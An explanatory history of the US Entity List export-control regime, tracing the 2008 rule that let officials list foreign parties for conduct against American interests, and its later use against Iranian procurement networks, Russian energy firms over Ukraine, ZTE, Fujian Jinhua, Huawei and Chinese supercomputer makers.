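BIS amended the order twice. In September 2006 it named further parties related to Mayrow. The second amendment, on June 8, 2007, added 16 persons, for a total of 33. It also extended the order to parties with no tie to Mayrow, and to their affiliates, if the government had reason to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that those parties had acquired or tried to acquire parts usable in such bombs. An order against one network had become a second, smaller list whose members BIS chose by their conduct. On June 5, 2007, BIS had proposed a rule that would add the same phrase to the grounds for placing parties on the Entity List.

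### The rule of August 2008

BIS published the final rule on August 21, 2008, after 14 months of comments and revision. It treated the rule as a foreign affairs matter, which meant the law did not require it to consult anyone, but it asked for comments to hear a variety of views. Congress had no vote on the rule. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the regulations, had expired in August 2001, and Bush had kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency. BIS reported the expansion to Congress on August 12, nine days before it took effect.

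Under the rule's test, which still governs most listings, the committee can list a party if there is reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can also list anyone acting on that party's behalf.

The older grounds for listing required officials to judge where American goods might end up. Section 744.11 also allows listings for conduct that involves no American goods. Suppose a shipyard repairs patrol boats for a government that the State Department has designated a sponsor of terrorism, uses no American parts and breaks neither American law nor the law of its own country. Before August 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no ground for listing the shipyard. Under the new rule it could, and American companies would then need a license to sell the yard even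 a printer. BIS's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities* (2008) confirms that the conduct need not violate American law or involve an export.

Commenters questioned all five of the rule's examples of conduct that could justify a listing, and BIS's answers show how broadly it meant each one to apply.

| Example in the rule | What commenters raised | What BIS answered or changed |
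|---|---|---|
| Supporting people engaged in acts of terror | No internationally agreed definition of terrorism exists | Common usage is clear enough; supplying parts as in the Mayrow case counts |
| Strengthening the military, or the capacity to support terrorism, of a designated state sponsor | Whether the example covers only governments | Anyone who helps such a government can qualify |
| Making, moving or servicing conventional weapons against US interests, or supplying parts or money for it | It could penalize lawful arms deals between other countries | No change |
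| Preventing an end-use check | It overlaps with the Unverified List | Reworded: the party's own conduct must have contributed to the failure, though it need not have refused outright |
| Conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR | It should cover only "imminent and serious" violations | No such threshold, but the committee must believe that reviewing sales in advance would help to prevent violations |

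The fourth example then required some fault on the company's part, a limit that BIS has since relaxed.

BIS also shortened the second example, which in the proposal had included actions detrimental to the human rights of the citizens of state sponsors of terrorism. It said only that the example was now "clearer and more focused", and its summary of the comments records no request for the deletion. The deletion had little practical effect because the examples are only illustrations, and the committee could still treat abuses as contrary to American foreign policy, as it did from 2019 onward. The deleted words also would not have covered abuses in China, which the State Department has never designated as a sponsor of terrorism.

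### What exporters objected to

BIS sorted the comments into 47 points and replied to each. Three commenters supported the principle of controls aimed at particular users. They thought such controls suited the threats of the time better than restrictions on whole countries and would let companies and officials focus their effort where the risk was. One pointed out that adding a name to the list caused little disruption for companies that already screened their customers. All three had reservations, however, and another commenter called the proposal "seriously flawed and imprecise".

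Much of the criticism was about vagueness. Commenters asked what conduct would put a company on the list, and who would decide what American interests were. One asked what would stop low-level officials from applying their own ideas of foreign policy. BIS replied that it could not describe in advance every act that might harm American interests, and that narrower examples would mislead readers into thinking other conduct was safe.

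This has some merit, since few people drafting rules in 1997 would have thought to mention the parts in a roadside bomb. But a foreign company can obey a rule against selling to Iran, while it can only guess what Washington will consider contrary to US interests in a few years. BIS pointed to the committee as a safeguard against arbitrary decisions, because several agencies vote and any of them can appeal. This protects the agencies from one another but doesn't help a company when they all agree.

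A former government employee who had worked on license reviews commented that much of the intelligence he or she had seen was poor or out of date, and that collection in recent years had concentrated on weapons of mass destruction. The commenter added that a Defense Department unit had at times supplied poor material of its own, and wanted the committee to use only reports that were less than two years old and certified by the Director of National Intelligence. BIS answered that this requirement would "arbitrarily restrict the Committee" and might exclude reliable information.

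BIS was right that a report's age is a crude measure of its worth, but it offered no other standard, saying that the committee would judge reliability case by case. The committee was about to move from well-studied weapons laboratories to obscure electronics dealers. The government probably knew much less about the dealers, and they would not see the evidence.

Other commenters worried that companies could be listed for conduct that was legal in their own countries, especially in allied states, such as selling arms under a defense agreement between two governments. They wanted the US government to raise such cases with the governments concerned, or to judge companies by international standards. BIS refused, saying that an exemption for lawful conduct would "undermine the purpose" of the rule because other countries did not always share American views, and that the State Department could still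 negotiate. This is the rule's clearest statement that BIS intended to use access to American goods as leverage over what foreigners did in their own countries.

Two comments warned that manufacturers abroad might "design out" American parts if any foreign company could lose its American supplies for reasons it could not foresee. BIS conceded that any export control carried some of this risk, but trusted the committee's "judicious review" to keep it small, in effect promising that listings would be few and well chosen. Another suggestion was that the committee always consider whether a listed firm could buy the same goods elsewhere, because a control on goods available elsewhere would reduce American sales without depriving the firm of anything. BIS left this to the committee's discretion.

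Commenters also asked that companies get a hearing before being listed. BIS replied that a listed company could petition for removal afterward, and that if BIS denied an exporter's license application, the listed company could appeal the denial. The second remedy is weaker than it sounds because it depends on an American supplier first applying for a license that BIS has said it will normally refuse.

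Some commenters made practical requests. One wanted BIS to give reasons for each entry, as a Japanese government warning list did, but BIS declined. Another asked for the names of Chinese companies in Chinese characters. A Chinese company's name can have several English spellings, so exporters had to guess which company an entry referred to. The Federal Register could not print the characters, so the commenter suggested that BIS put them on its website. BIS agreed that this would help but said it lacked the resources. Three commenters asked how the rules applied to the subsidiaries and affiliates of listed companies, and BIS promised guidance in the near future.

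### The first names

The committee used its new power a month later. On September 22, 2008, BIS added 108 persons to the list. They took up 115 entries because seven of them had addresses in more than one country. The additions included all 33 parties named in General Order No. 3, which BIS abolished. The other 75 were new, and the government suspected them of the same kind of purchases. Every entry required a license for all items subject to the EAR, and BIS would generally deny applications.

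These entries were very different from those of the 1990s. Twenty-five were in Iran and 19 in Hong Kong, and others were in Canada, Egypt, Germany, Kuwait, Lebanon and Malaysia. Many named individuals. Seven of the Iranian entries were for the same building, 34 Mansour Street in Tehran, and two companies and a person in Guangzhou shared an office. Several of the Hong Kong firms operated from units in industrial buildings. An entry for a nuclear laboratory stays accurate for years because the laboratory cannot easily move or change its name. An electronics dealer in a rented room can do both within weeks, and naming everyone at an address was probably meant to make that harder.

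BIS justified the listings under the example about terrorism. In August it had written that supplying parts as in the Mayrow case would count as supporting people engaged in acts of terror. In September it went further and described the parties in the general order as "persons engaged in acts of terror" themselves. The published evidence does not support either claim very well. BIS said that the parties had acquired or tried to acquire components "capable of being used" in bombs, a description that fits many ordinary electronic parts, and it did not say that any particular dealer had knowingly supplied a bomb maker. The example about conventional weapons, which covers anyone who supplies parts for them, would have fitted the case without an accusation of terrorism.

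The second set of listings came on December 5, 2008, and explained even less. BIS added 15 persons under 16 entries in Iran, Singapore and the United Kingdom, including the Singapore companies Monarch Aviation and Gryphon Aerospace. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2008), published in the Federal Register, repeats the general test and mentions that the rule has five examples, but does not say which one applied or what anyone had done. It says the committee found the 15 to be involved in activities that "could be contrary" to American interests, which is looser than the test's wording, "are contrary". A commenter had warned that section 744.11 was so broad that citing it would hide the reason for a listing, and this happened within four months of the rule.

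### How much the open wording allowed

Most later uses of the list needed section 744.11 or a similar rule. Under the grounds in force before August 2008, BIS could not have listed a company for helping a government monitor its citizens or for damaging an American industry, unless the company also met one of those grounds, such as a link to a weapons program. Because the new test refers to American "interests", each administration can apply it according to its own view of those interests without amending the rule.

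But the government could impose such restrictions without the rule's wording. General Order No. 3 had put the same burden on 33 parties without any suitable ground in the regulations, so an administration determined to cut off a foreign company in 2006 could do it by writing a special order. The rule made this easier by giving a standing committee a general test and a fixed procedure. The committee could now add a name by majority vote, without anyone first having to create a legal basis.

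The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have expected the rule to be a modest tool. In *BIS publishes rule for expanding entity list* (2008), Under Secretary Mario Mancuso said the rule would deny controlled technology to "those who threaten the security of the United States" while making trade with legitimate customers easier. BIS estimated that it would receive five requests for removal a year, each taking three hours to prepare.

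BIS left the test open deliberately. Commenters had proposed a threshold of seriousness, a limit on the age of intelligence, an exemption for lawful conduct, reference to international standards and a hearing before listing. BIS rejected all of these proposals, any of which would have made some later listings harder. It promised restraint, but relied on the judgment of the officials who would sit on the committee to provide it. The committee first used the test against companies over human rights abuses eleven years later.

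## 2009 to 2016: procurement networks and the first listings over Ukraine

After its first two rounds of additions in 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the test in section 744.11 its usual ground for listing. Until 2014 it used the test largely against traders who bought American goods for Iran, armed groups or foreign militaries. In April 2014, a few weeks after Russia seized Crimea, BIS began to list Russian and Crimean companies under the same test, alongside Treasury sanctions. By September 2016 it had added at least 150 names over Ukraine, including an oil and gas field.

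*United States Entity List*, a 2021 analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, counts 832 companies and individuals that BIS added between 2010 and 2020, 420 percent more than in the previous decade. It also reports that the whole list grew ninefold, to nearly 1,200. The two figures can't both be right unless they count different things, because a list that reached 1,200 after 832 additions can have grown only slightly more than threefold.

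### Radio modules by way of Singapore

On October 31, 2011, the Bureau of Industry and Security added 15 persons to the Entity List under 25 entries: ten in Singapore, seven in Hong Kong, five in mainland China and three in Iran. Its notice, *Addition of Certain Persons on the Entity List* (2011), described a "complex and layered network" that used roundabout routes and false shipping documents to get American goods to Iran and China.

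The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Individuals Indicted in a Fraud Conspiracy Involving Exports to Iran* describes the central case as prosecutors alleged it. A Minnesota company made radio modules that connect office computers and printers wirelessly. With a strong antenna, a module can send data as far as 40 miles, so a bomb maker can also use it in a remote detonator. Hossein Larijani, an Iranian, controlled a Singapore company called Opto Electronics from Iran and told his employee there, Wong Yuh Lan, to order the modules. Between June 2007 and February 2008 the group bought 6,000 of them in five shipments, telling the manufacturer that Singapore was their final destination. False documents filed with the US government listed their use as a telecommunications project there. Each shipment then went to Iran by air. Starting in May 2008, coalition forces in Iraq found at least 16 of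 the modules in unexploded bombs. The defendants allegedly made tens of thousands of dollars.

Sending the modules to Iran was already illegal, so the listing mainly affected sellers who believed the story about Singapore. They now needed a license for any sale to these buyers.

The October 2011 listings came more than three years too late to stop the 6,000 modules. BIS had listed Opto Electronics in January 2010, and a grand jury in Washington indicted Larijani and the others that September. But the court kept the indictment sealed until October 2011, when the Singapore authorities arrested four of the defendants and BIS listed the rest of the network. Publishing the names earlier would presumably have warned the suspects, but the delay meant that for more than a year American suppliers could not learn from the list that prosecutors had already charged some of their potential customers.

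Larijani also tried to get Opto off the list. He repeatedly contacted the Commerce Department from Iran, and officials told him that he would have to disclose any dealings with Majid Kakavand, an Iranian whom the United States had charged with illegally exporting American goods to Iran, some of them to military bodies in its nuclear and missile programs. Larijani denied three times that he had had any dealings with Kakavand. According to the indictment, the two had discussed business at least five times between 2006 and 2009. Prosecutors added a charge of obstructing the department's proceeding.

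Seven of the 15 persons were helpers. They included three Hong Kong companies that BIS called fronts, a Tehran freight forwarder, and a Singapore firm at the same address as Corezing International, one of the main companies. BIS explained what most of the helpers had done, which it had not done for anybody in December 2008. The entries show the kinds of aliases and addresses that exporters' screening software has to handle. Lim Kow Seng also went by Mike Knight and James Wong. One of Larijani's Tehran addresses is "Near to Flower Shop". Luo Jie, a director of three of the companies, had seven addresses in Hong Kong, two of which appear to be the same flat.

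Lim Yong Nam, one of the defendants, pleaded guilty to a federal charge (U.S. Department of Justice, *Singapore Man Pleads Guilty to Plot Involving Illegal Exports*). He entered the plea on December 15, 2016 (Iran Watch, *Singapore Man Pleads Guilty to Plot Involving Illegal Exports*, 2016), almost nine years after the last shipment.

### What a routine notice looked like

By the middle of the decade BIS was putting unrelated cases into one rule and giving each a few sentences. A Federal Register notice of August 1, 2014, added 16 persons in three groups. Four in the United Arab Emirates, one with a second address in Tehran, had been involved in an attempt to send Iran a lathe. Two construction companies and three men named Mangal, all in Afghanistan, had supported a designated terrorist organization that fought American and allied forces. The other seven were Chinese, and BIS accused five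 of them of illicitly obtaining goods and technology for military use.

The other two Chinese parties were the businessman Su Bin and the firm PRC Lode Technology, whom BIS accused of breaking into the computers of American defense contractors to steal military technology. The license requirement could stop them from buying American goods but did little to prevent theft, so the listing seems to have been mainly a public accusation.

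The drafting also showed signs of routine. BIS described the lathe case as conduct that risked violating the export rules, the fifth example in section 744.11, but cited the second example, which concerns the military strength of state sponsors of terrorism. It also spelled one man's name Mujhid in the explanation and Mujahid in the entry.

The annual review of the list also led BIS to remove two persons in Singapore and two in Taiwan in December 2011, in a rule that added persons in the United Arab Emirates, according to the Federal Register. Companies in the Emirates, like those in Singapore, appealed to Iranian buyers largely because American sellers saw their orders as ordinary business from a trading port. Until 2016 nearly all the companies that BIS listed for supplying Iran were small. That March it listed ZTE, one of China's largest makers of telecommunications equipment, on similar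 grounds.

### India's laboratories come off

On January 25, 2011, BIS removed nine Indian organizations from the Entity List: the missile maker Bharat Dynamics, four defense laboratories (including the Missile Research and Development Complex) and four centers of the Indian Space Research Organization. President Barack Obama and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had agreed on this in a joint statement the previous November. In the rule, BIS cited India's general record on nonproliferation and its commitment to international export control standards, but did not claim that any of the nine had changed its work. It described the rule as "not discretionary" because the two leaders had already decided the matter.

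In return, India agreed to move toward the full export control requirements of the four international groups that coordinate such controls, while the United States supported its entry into them. BIS also moved India from three groups of countries that faced extra restrictions over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles to a favored group with the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The American ambassador, Timothy Roemer, called the change "a visible symbol of our robust strategic partnership", according to the U.S. Embassy in New Delhi's *U.S. Government removes Indian organizations from 'Entity List'* (2011).

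Removing the nine Indian organizations from the list worked better as a symbol than as a trade measure, at least at first. The embassy promised them "access to the most sophisticated technologies", but exporters still needed a license to send missile technology to any country except Canada, or to send any item they knew was for an Indian nuclear explosive or a rocket to deliver one. The Export Law Blog's *U.S. Implemented India Export Reforms Today* (2011) pointed out on the day of the change that the Department of Atomic Energy's bodies were still on the list. The Indian government later told Parliament in a written reply that its space and defense organizations had not yet started any transactions with American agencies as a result of the change.

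### In step with the Treasury

Russian forces took control of Crimea in late February and March 2014. In March, President Obama signed three executive orders that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people and companies connected with the seizure, or restrict dealings with whole sectors of the Russian economy. A fourth, in December, banned most American trade with Crimea. The orders directed other agencies to help carry them out, and BIS did so by listing companies that the Treasury had designated.

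The two measures overlap, but a Treasury freeze binds Americans, while an Entity List entry also binds foreign dealers who resell American goods.

The first company listed over Ukraine was Chernomorneftegaz, a Crimean oil and gas producer that belonged to Ukraine's state company Naftogaz until the Crimean parliament seized it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed it on April 16, 2014, under a new heading, "Crimea (Occupied)", with a cross-reference under Ukraine. The case did not fit section 744.11 well, because that section concerns a party's own activities and the company was, in effect, the stolen property. The Treasury had called the company complicit in the theft of Ukrainian state assets, but in the rule, on govinfo, BIS said only that the company and its assets "were misappropriated". In BIS's *Commerce Department Announces Move Against Russian Expropriation of Ukrainian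 Company* (2014), Under Secretary Eric Hirschhorn said that the listing "sends a strong message" of American condemnation.

Seven more rules followed by September 2016.

| Date | Persons added | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 1 | Chernomorneftegaz |
| July 2014 | 11 | Eight Russian arms makers, two separatist "republics", a Crimean oil terminal |
| August 2014 | 1 | United Shipbuilding Corporation |
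| September 2014 | 10 | Five air defense and weapons firms, five oil and gas companies |
| August 2015 | 1 | Yuzhno-Kirinskoye oil and gas field |
| September 2015 | 29 | 15 Rosneft subsidiaries, six Crimean port and ferry companies |
| December 2015 | 16 | Further parties tied to the existing sanctions |
| September 2016 | 81 | 51 Gazprom subsidiaries, 18 firms operating in Crimea, 11 electronics and trading firms |

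The July 2014 rule listed arms makers including Kalashnikov and the tank builder Uralvagonzavod. It also listed the Donetsk and Luhansk "People's Republics", the separatist organizations in eastern Ukraine, but the Federal Register notice gives their addresses only as "Donetsk Region" and "Luhansk Region". An exporter with a customer in Donetsk had to work out whether that customer belonged to the listed organization there.

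### Gazprom, Rosneft and Lukoil

Oil and gas were harder to restrict because Europe depended on Russian supplies, which the American government did not want to interrupt. It therefore aimed at future production. Visual Compliance's *U.S. Commerce Department Expands Export Restrictions on Russia* reproduces a BIS press release saying that the controls would not interfere with current supply but would make it difficult to develop "long-term, technically challenging future projects". BIS targeted wells in water deeper than 500 feet, offshore Arctic wells, and shale wells.

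BIS restricted goods first. From August 6, 2014, exporters needed a license to send certain items, such as drilling rigs, drill pipe, high-pressure pumps and software for hydraulic fracturing, to anyone in Russia if they knew that the items were for one of these projects or could not determine whether they were. BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the project could produce oil. BIS normally lets shipments already on their way continue, but in the Federal Register notice it made no such allowance for the newly controlled goods, "given the foreign policy objective".

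Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Russian Sanctions* (2014), effective September 17, added five buyers to the list: Gazprom, its oil subsidiary Gazprom Neft, Lukoil, Rosneft and Surgutneftegas. These entries cover all items subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, but only for the three kinds of project.

The two measures fit together as follows, for goods leaving the United States.

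| Sale | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Drill pipe to Rosneft for a conventional oil field on land | No |
| Drill pipe to any Russian firm for an Arctic offshore oil well | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Office printers to an unlisted Russian firm for the same well | No |
| Office printers to Rosneft for the same well | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Office printers to Rosneft, when the seller cannot find out where they will go | Yes |
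| Office printers to Gazprom for a deepwater field that can produce only gas | Yes, without the presumption of denial |

An ordinary entry, such as Uralvagonzavod's, would have required a license for every sale in the table to a listed company. For Gazprom, that would have included parts for the pipelines that supplied Europe. The narrower entry left most of a company's business alone, but sellers could not always tell which orders it covered. Rosneft's purchasing office in Moscow might order printers for a refinery and an Arctic platform on the same day. A seller who could not tell where the printers were going needed a license, just like one who knew they were going to the platform. A cautious seller would demand a written statement of the use or decline the order.

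BIS probably chose the Entity List because no list of goods could cover everything a drilling project needs, while only a few companies could run such projects. The list also applied to foreign resellers. On September 12 the Treasury banned Americans from supplying the same five companies with goods, technology and most services for the same kinds of oil project, and gave them until September 26 to wind down existing business, according to the insurer Steamship Mutual. The European Union adopted similar measures on September 12. The Treasury did not freeze the assets of Gazprom or Rosneft, although BIS mistakenly described both companies as "blocked" in later notices.

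### An oil field on the list

On August 7, 2015, BIS listed Gazprom's Yuzhno-Kirinskoye Field in the Sea of Okhotsk, off Russia's Pacific coast, and required a license to send any item subject to the EAR there. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Moves into Uncharted Waters* called this the first time, to the firm's knowledge, that BIS had put a particular destination or end use on the list.

Gazprom's existing entry on the list covered deepwater projects but not purchases by a drilling contractor. An exporter could also argue that this was a gas field and so avoid the presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Russian Sanctions* (2015) closed both gaps. BIS declared that the field reportedly held substantial oil reserves, and it applied the license requirement to every supplier and buyer. It used the "is informed" process, as it had to publish the first Entity List in 1997.

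*U.S. Adds Russian Oil Field To Sanctions List* (The Moscow Times, 2015) reported that the Kremlin promptly criticized the listing. BIS said it could not give advance notice because people at the field might "set up additional aliases". This was standard wording about a risk that is real with trading companies but unlikely with an oil field.

### What happened to the projects

The best-known project halted by the September 2014 measures was in the Kara Sea, in the Russian Arctic, where ExxonMobil and Rosneft were drilling their first well together when the measures took effect. Rosneft announced at the end of the month that they had found oil. Exxon stopped work within weeks, and in 2018 it said it would withdraw from its joint ventures with Rosneft. Western companies also halted joint shale projects with Russian partners.

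It is hard to tell how much of this the Entity List caused. Exxon is an American company, so the Treasury's ban would have forced it out whether or not Rosneft was on the list. The list's own effect would have been on foreign companies that used American equipment, but there is no public record of sales that a Norwegian or Korean supplier decided not to attempt. The price of oil also fell by more than half between June 2014 and January 2015, which made Arctic and shale wells unattractive anyway. Russia's total oil output kept rising through 2016, but this does not show that the restrictions failed, because BIS had targeted fields that would have begun producing years later.

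### Sanctions by name

BIS called these measures sanctions, and the word appears in the titles of most of its Ukraine rules from August 2014 on. In a Federal Register notice of September 2015, BIS wrote that it was adding parties "for violating international law and fueling the conflict in eastern Ukraine", and it repeated the phrase in December in another notice titled *Russian Sanctions* (2015). The Belfer Center's analysis describes executive orders as the main way companies get on the list. This is true of the Ukraine listings but not of cases such as Larijani's, which BIS decided on the evidence about each party.

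In the Ukraine cases, BIS usually based its listings on a company's industry, location or connections. It listed arms makers because they operated in Russia's defense sector, the port of Yalta because it operated in Crimea, and a Finnish aviation company, Airfix Aviation, because of its link to Gennady Timchenko, a Russian businessman under Treasury sanctions. In its notices, BIS did not accuse any of these companies of diverting American goods. When it listed arms makers in 2014, BIS added that reviewing exports in advance would help protect American interests, but that reason could apply to any company, and BIS left it out of the September 2016 notice.

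Some listings were still preventive. The 15 Rosneft subsidiaries that BIS listed in 2015 included refineries, which do not drill in the Arctic, and the 51 Gazprom subsidiaries it listed in 2016 included Gazprom Telekom and Gazprom Personal. Their entries have the same narrow license requirement as their parents', so they changed almost nothing for a refinery buying refinery parts. They mattered only if Rosneft or Gazprom tried to buy drilling equipment through a subsidiary. Since an entry does not cover subsidiaries, BIS had to list them one by one to block that route. It described the additions as a way to "ensure the efficacy of existing sanctions".

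The clearest case of prevention is a group of 11 companies in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Russian Sanctions* (2016). Instead of following the Treasury, BIS designated these companies itself under one of the executive orders, in consultation with the other agencies. They included the Russian chipmakers Angstrem and Mikron, which could benefit from American equipment and parts, and two trading companies, Giovan and Technopole, which shared a suite in Hong Kong and also had addresses in New Delhi.

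The two purposes also differ in how much a listed company can do to get itself removed. A dealer in Dubai can stop shipping goods to Iran and ask the committee to remove it. The port of Yalta could not stop operating in Crimea, and Gazprom's subsidiaries could not choose a different owner, so their removal depended on a change of policy in Moscow or Washington.

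## 2018 to 2020: Fujian Jinhua, Huawei and SMIC

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists a small dealer in Dubai, few American companies are affected, but listing a large electronics manufacturer also hurts the American companies that sell it parts in bulk. In March 2016 BIS listed the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, then eased the restrictions within weeks. Between October 2018 and December 2020 it listed the memory chip maker Fujian Jinhua, the telecommunications company Huawei, five supercomputer organizations and the chipmaker SMIC. It also changed its rules so that chip factories in other countries needed American permission to supply Huawei.

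### ZTE on and off the list

BIS listed ZTE on March 8, 2016, for sending American goods to Iran, citing the company's own files. An internal ZTE document set out a plan to move controlled items there through "detached" companies, meaning shell companies. According to *Additions to the Entity List* (2016), an affiliate called ZTE Kangxun was to buy the items and pass them to a Chinese trading company, Beijing 8-Star, which would sign the contracts with Iranian customers and reexport the goods. ZTE Parsian in Tehran would supply the engineering. BIS listed all four companies with a presumption of denial and posted the documents on its website, publishing more evidence than it had for all but a few earlier listings.

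On March 24, sixteen days later, BIS temporarily lifted the new requirements for ZTE and ZTE Kangxun and restored the terms that had applied on March 7. It did this with a temporary general license, a rule that lets any exporter deal with a listed party for a set period without applying for its own license. ZTE had asked to come off the list and had made "binding commitments" to the government, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2016) does not describe them. The license ran until June 30, and BIS could renew it if the government decided, "in its sole discretion", that ZTE was keeping those commitments.

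BIS extended the license four times, the last time to March 29, 2017. The listing therefore held up ZTE's American supplies for little more than two weeks. For the following year, ZTE risked losing them again every few months, when the license was due to expire.

In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, including a then-record $661 million civil penalty to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). On March 29 the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that controls the list, removed ZTE and ZTE Kangxun. The same rule, BIS's *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017), added Shi Lirong, who had been ZTE's chief executive when the documents were signed and had approved one of them. Beijing 8-Star and ZTE Parsian stayed on the list.

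The better-known ban on ZTE came a year later and was not an Entity List measure. Under the 2017 settlement, ZTE had accepted a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended on condition that the company complied with its terms. BIS activated the order on April 15, 2018. The Commerce Department explained in *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible for the Iran sales and had instead paid them full bonuses.

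A denial order is harsher than a listing. A seller may get a license to supply a listed company, but a denial order bars the company from taking part in any transaction subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and bars everyone else from exporting with it. The assistant secretary for export enforcement also decides alone, without the committee. ZTE suspended its major operations. In May, President Trump signaled that he would intervene to get the company back in business (Bushell-Embling, 2018, *US formally overturns import ban on ZTE*), and the department reached a new settlement in June.

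ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its whole board and senior leadership. For ten years, it also had to keep a team of compliance officers chosen by the Commerce Department and reporting to it. The department lifted the order in July (US Commerce Department, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018) and replaced it with another suspended order lasting ten years. Members of Congress from both parties supported legislation to restore the ban, according to the law firm alert *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018).

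### The Export Control Reform Act

On August 13, 2018, Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defense act. For the previous 17 years, presidents had used emergency powers to keep the export regulations, including the Entity List, in force, issuing a new notice each August. The new act gave BIS permanent legal authority for the regulations.

The act kept every existing rule, order and license in effect, including the list's current entries and the listing criteria in section 744.11. It also exempted export control rules from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delayed effective date.

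BIS had already been skipping those steps. In its 2016 notice on ZTE, it claimed the exemption for military and foreign affairs and repeated its usual argument that advance warning would help a company evade the listing. In its October 2018 notice on Fujian Jinhua, it needed only a sentence citing the new act. The act changed little in practice, but it removed one argument for challenging a listing over lack of notice. BIS later relied on it for a much bigger step, the 2020 controls on foreign-made chips.

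### Fujian Jinhua and the market for memory chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company on October 30, 2018. According to its notice, *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), the End-User Review Committee judged that the company might well engage in activities that "could have a negative impact" on national security. The notice does not describe those activities or mention memory chips.

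The US Commerce Department explained the listing in a press release, *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018). Jinhua was close to finishing a large factory for DRAM, the memory that holds the data computers and phones are working on. The department said the extra production, "in light of the likely U.S.-origin technology", threatened the long-term viability of American companies that supply DRAM for military systems.

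The Commerce Department feared that Jinhua, with state backing, might flood the market with cheap chips and drive American makers out of business, and that the military would then lose a supplier, according to Lawder (2018) in *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*, a Reuters report. The argument depends on forecasts about prices, bankruptcies and the military's alternatives, and the department published no figures for any of them. The factory had an eventual cost of $5.3 billion and a planned output of 60,000 wafers a month, according to Clarke (2018) in *US ban set to thwart Chinese DRAM entry*. Wafers are the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips.

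The phrase about American technology pointed to a dispute with Micron, an Idaho memory chip maker. Micron had sued Jinhua and its Taiwanese technology supplier, United Microelectronics, in December 2017 over the theft of its trade secrets, and the companies were still in court when BIS acted. BIS did not cite theft as grounds for the listing. Micron would have had to prove the theft in court, but the committee needed only reasonable cause to believe that Jinhua posed a risk.

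The United States had made earlier listings to keep American goods from buyers who might use them dangerously. It listed Jinhua to stop a foreign competitor from selling an ordinary product too cheaply. None of the five examples in section 744.11 covers that reason, so the listing depended entirely on the section's general wording about American interests.

The timing mattered as much as the reason because Jinhua was still fitting out its factory and depended on components from California, according to Lawfare, an online publication on national security law. A factory still waiting for its machines cannot open, while one already running can keep operating for a while with the machines it has.

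BIS gave a related reason in December 2020, when it listed Tianjin University, two companies and five individuals for the systematic theft of trade secrets from American corporations. A grand jury had indicted the five in 2015 over secrets belonging to the chip companies Avago and Skyworks, so BIS could point to specific charges, though they were more than five years old.

### Huawei and its affiliates

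BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in 26 countries and territories on May 16, 2019, citing alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. Federal prosecutors in New York had indicted Huawei on 13 counts, which included sending goods, technology and banking services from the United States to Iran without a Treasury license and conspiring to obstruct the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites the indictment to "illustrate" activities contrary to American interests and gives no other example. It does not mention spying or the security of Huawei's network equipment, the main subjects of public argument about the company.

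The charges resembled those against ZTE, but ZTE had admitted its conduct before its case ended, while the committee acted against Huawei on the basis of an indictment alone.

BIS listed the 68 affiliates because Huawei might otherwise use them to get around its own listing. It accused few of them of any wrongdoing. Thirty-five were in mainland China, six were in Hong Kong, and the rest were in other countries, including Jamaica and Madagascar. They included the chip designer HiSilicon, a training school and a small-loan company. BIS left out Huawei's American subsidiaries, which it cannot list.

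BIS added 46 more Huawei affiliates in August 2019 and 38 in August 2020. The restrictions then covered 153 Huawei companies in 51 countries, according to the law firm Orrick's *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020). The number of entries was lower because BIS had put several affiliates into some of them. In May 2020, Huawei and its listed affiliates numbered 115 but took up 93 entries.

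Every Huawei entry covers all items subject to the EAR, and at the time of listing, license applications faced a presumption of denial. But within days BIS issued a temporary general license, as it had for ZTE (Bureau of Industry and Security (2019)). Huawei's license was narrower, permitting only certain transactions, whereas ZTE's had restored the earlier rules in full. BIS kept extending Huawei's license for more than a year and asked for public comments on whether to continue. The last extension, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2020), ran to August 13, 2020.

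BIS then let the license lapse and kept only a part related to cybersecurity, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of Commerce tightens export control rules*. Suppliers that still wanted to sell to Huawei had to apply for individual licenses.

### The supercomputer makers

On June 24, 2019, five weeks after listing Huawei, BIS added five Chinese computing organizations. Its reason was military, and much closer to the list's original purpose than its reasons for listing Jinhua and Huawei.

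The most important of the five were Sugon, a maker of high-performance computers, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. They and the National University of Defense Technology were leading China's effort to build an exascale computer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. According to the notice on govinfo, Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its computers, and a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute.

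BIS had listed the defense university in February 2015 for using American processors in supercomputers that BIS believed were used to simulate nuclear explosions. The university then kept buying under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, at four addresses that were not on the list. BIS added the name and the addresses to the entry. Exporters who screened customers by name had presumably been shipping to a listed party for four years without knowing it.

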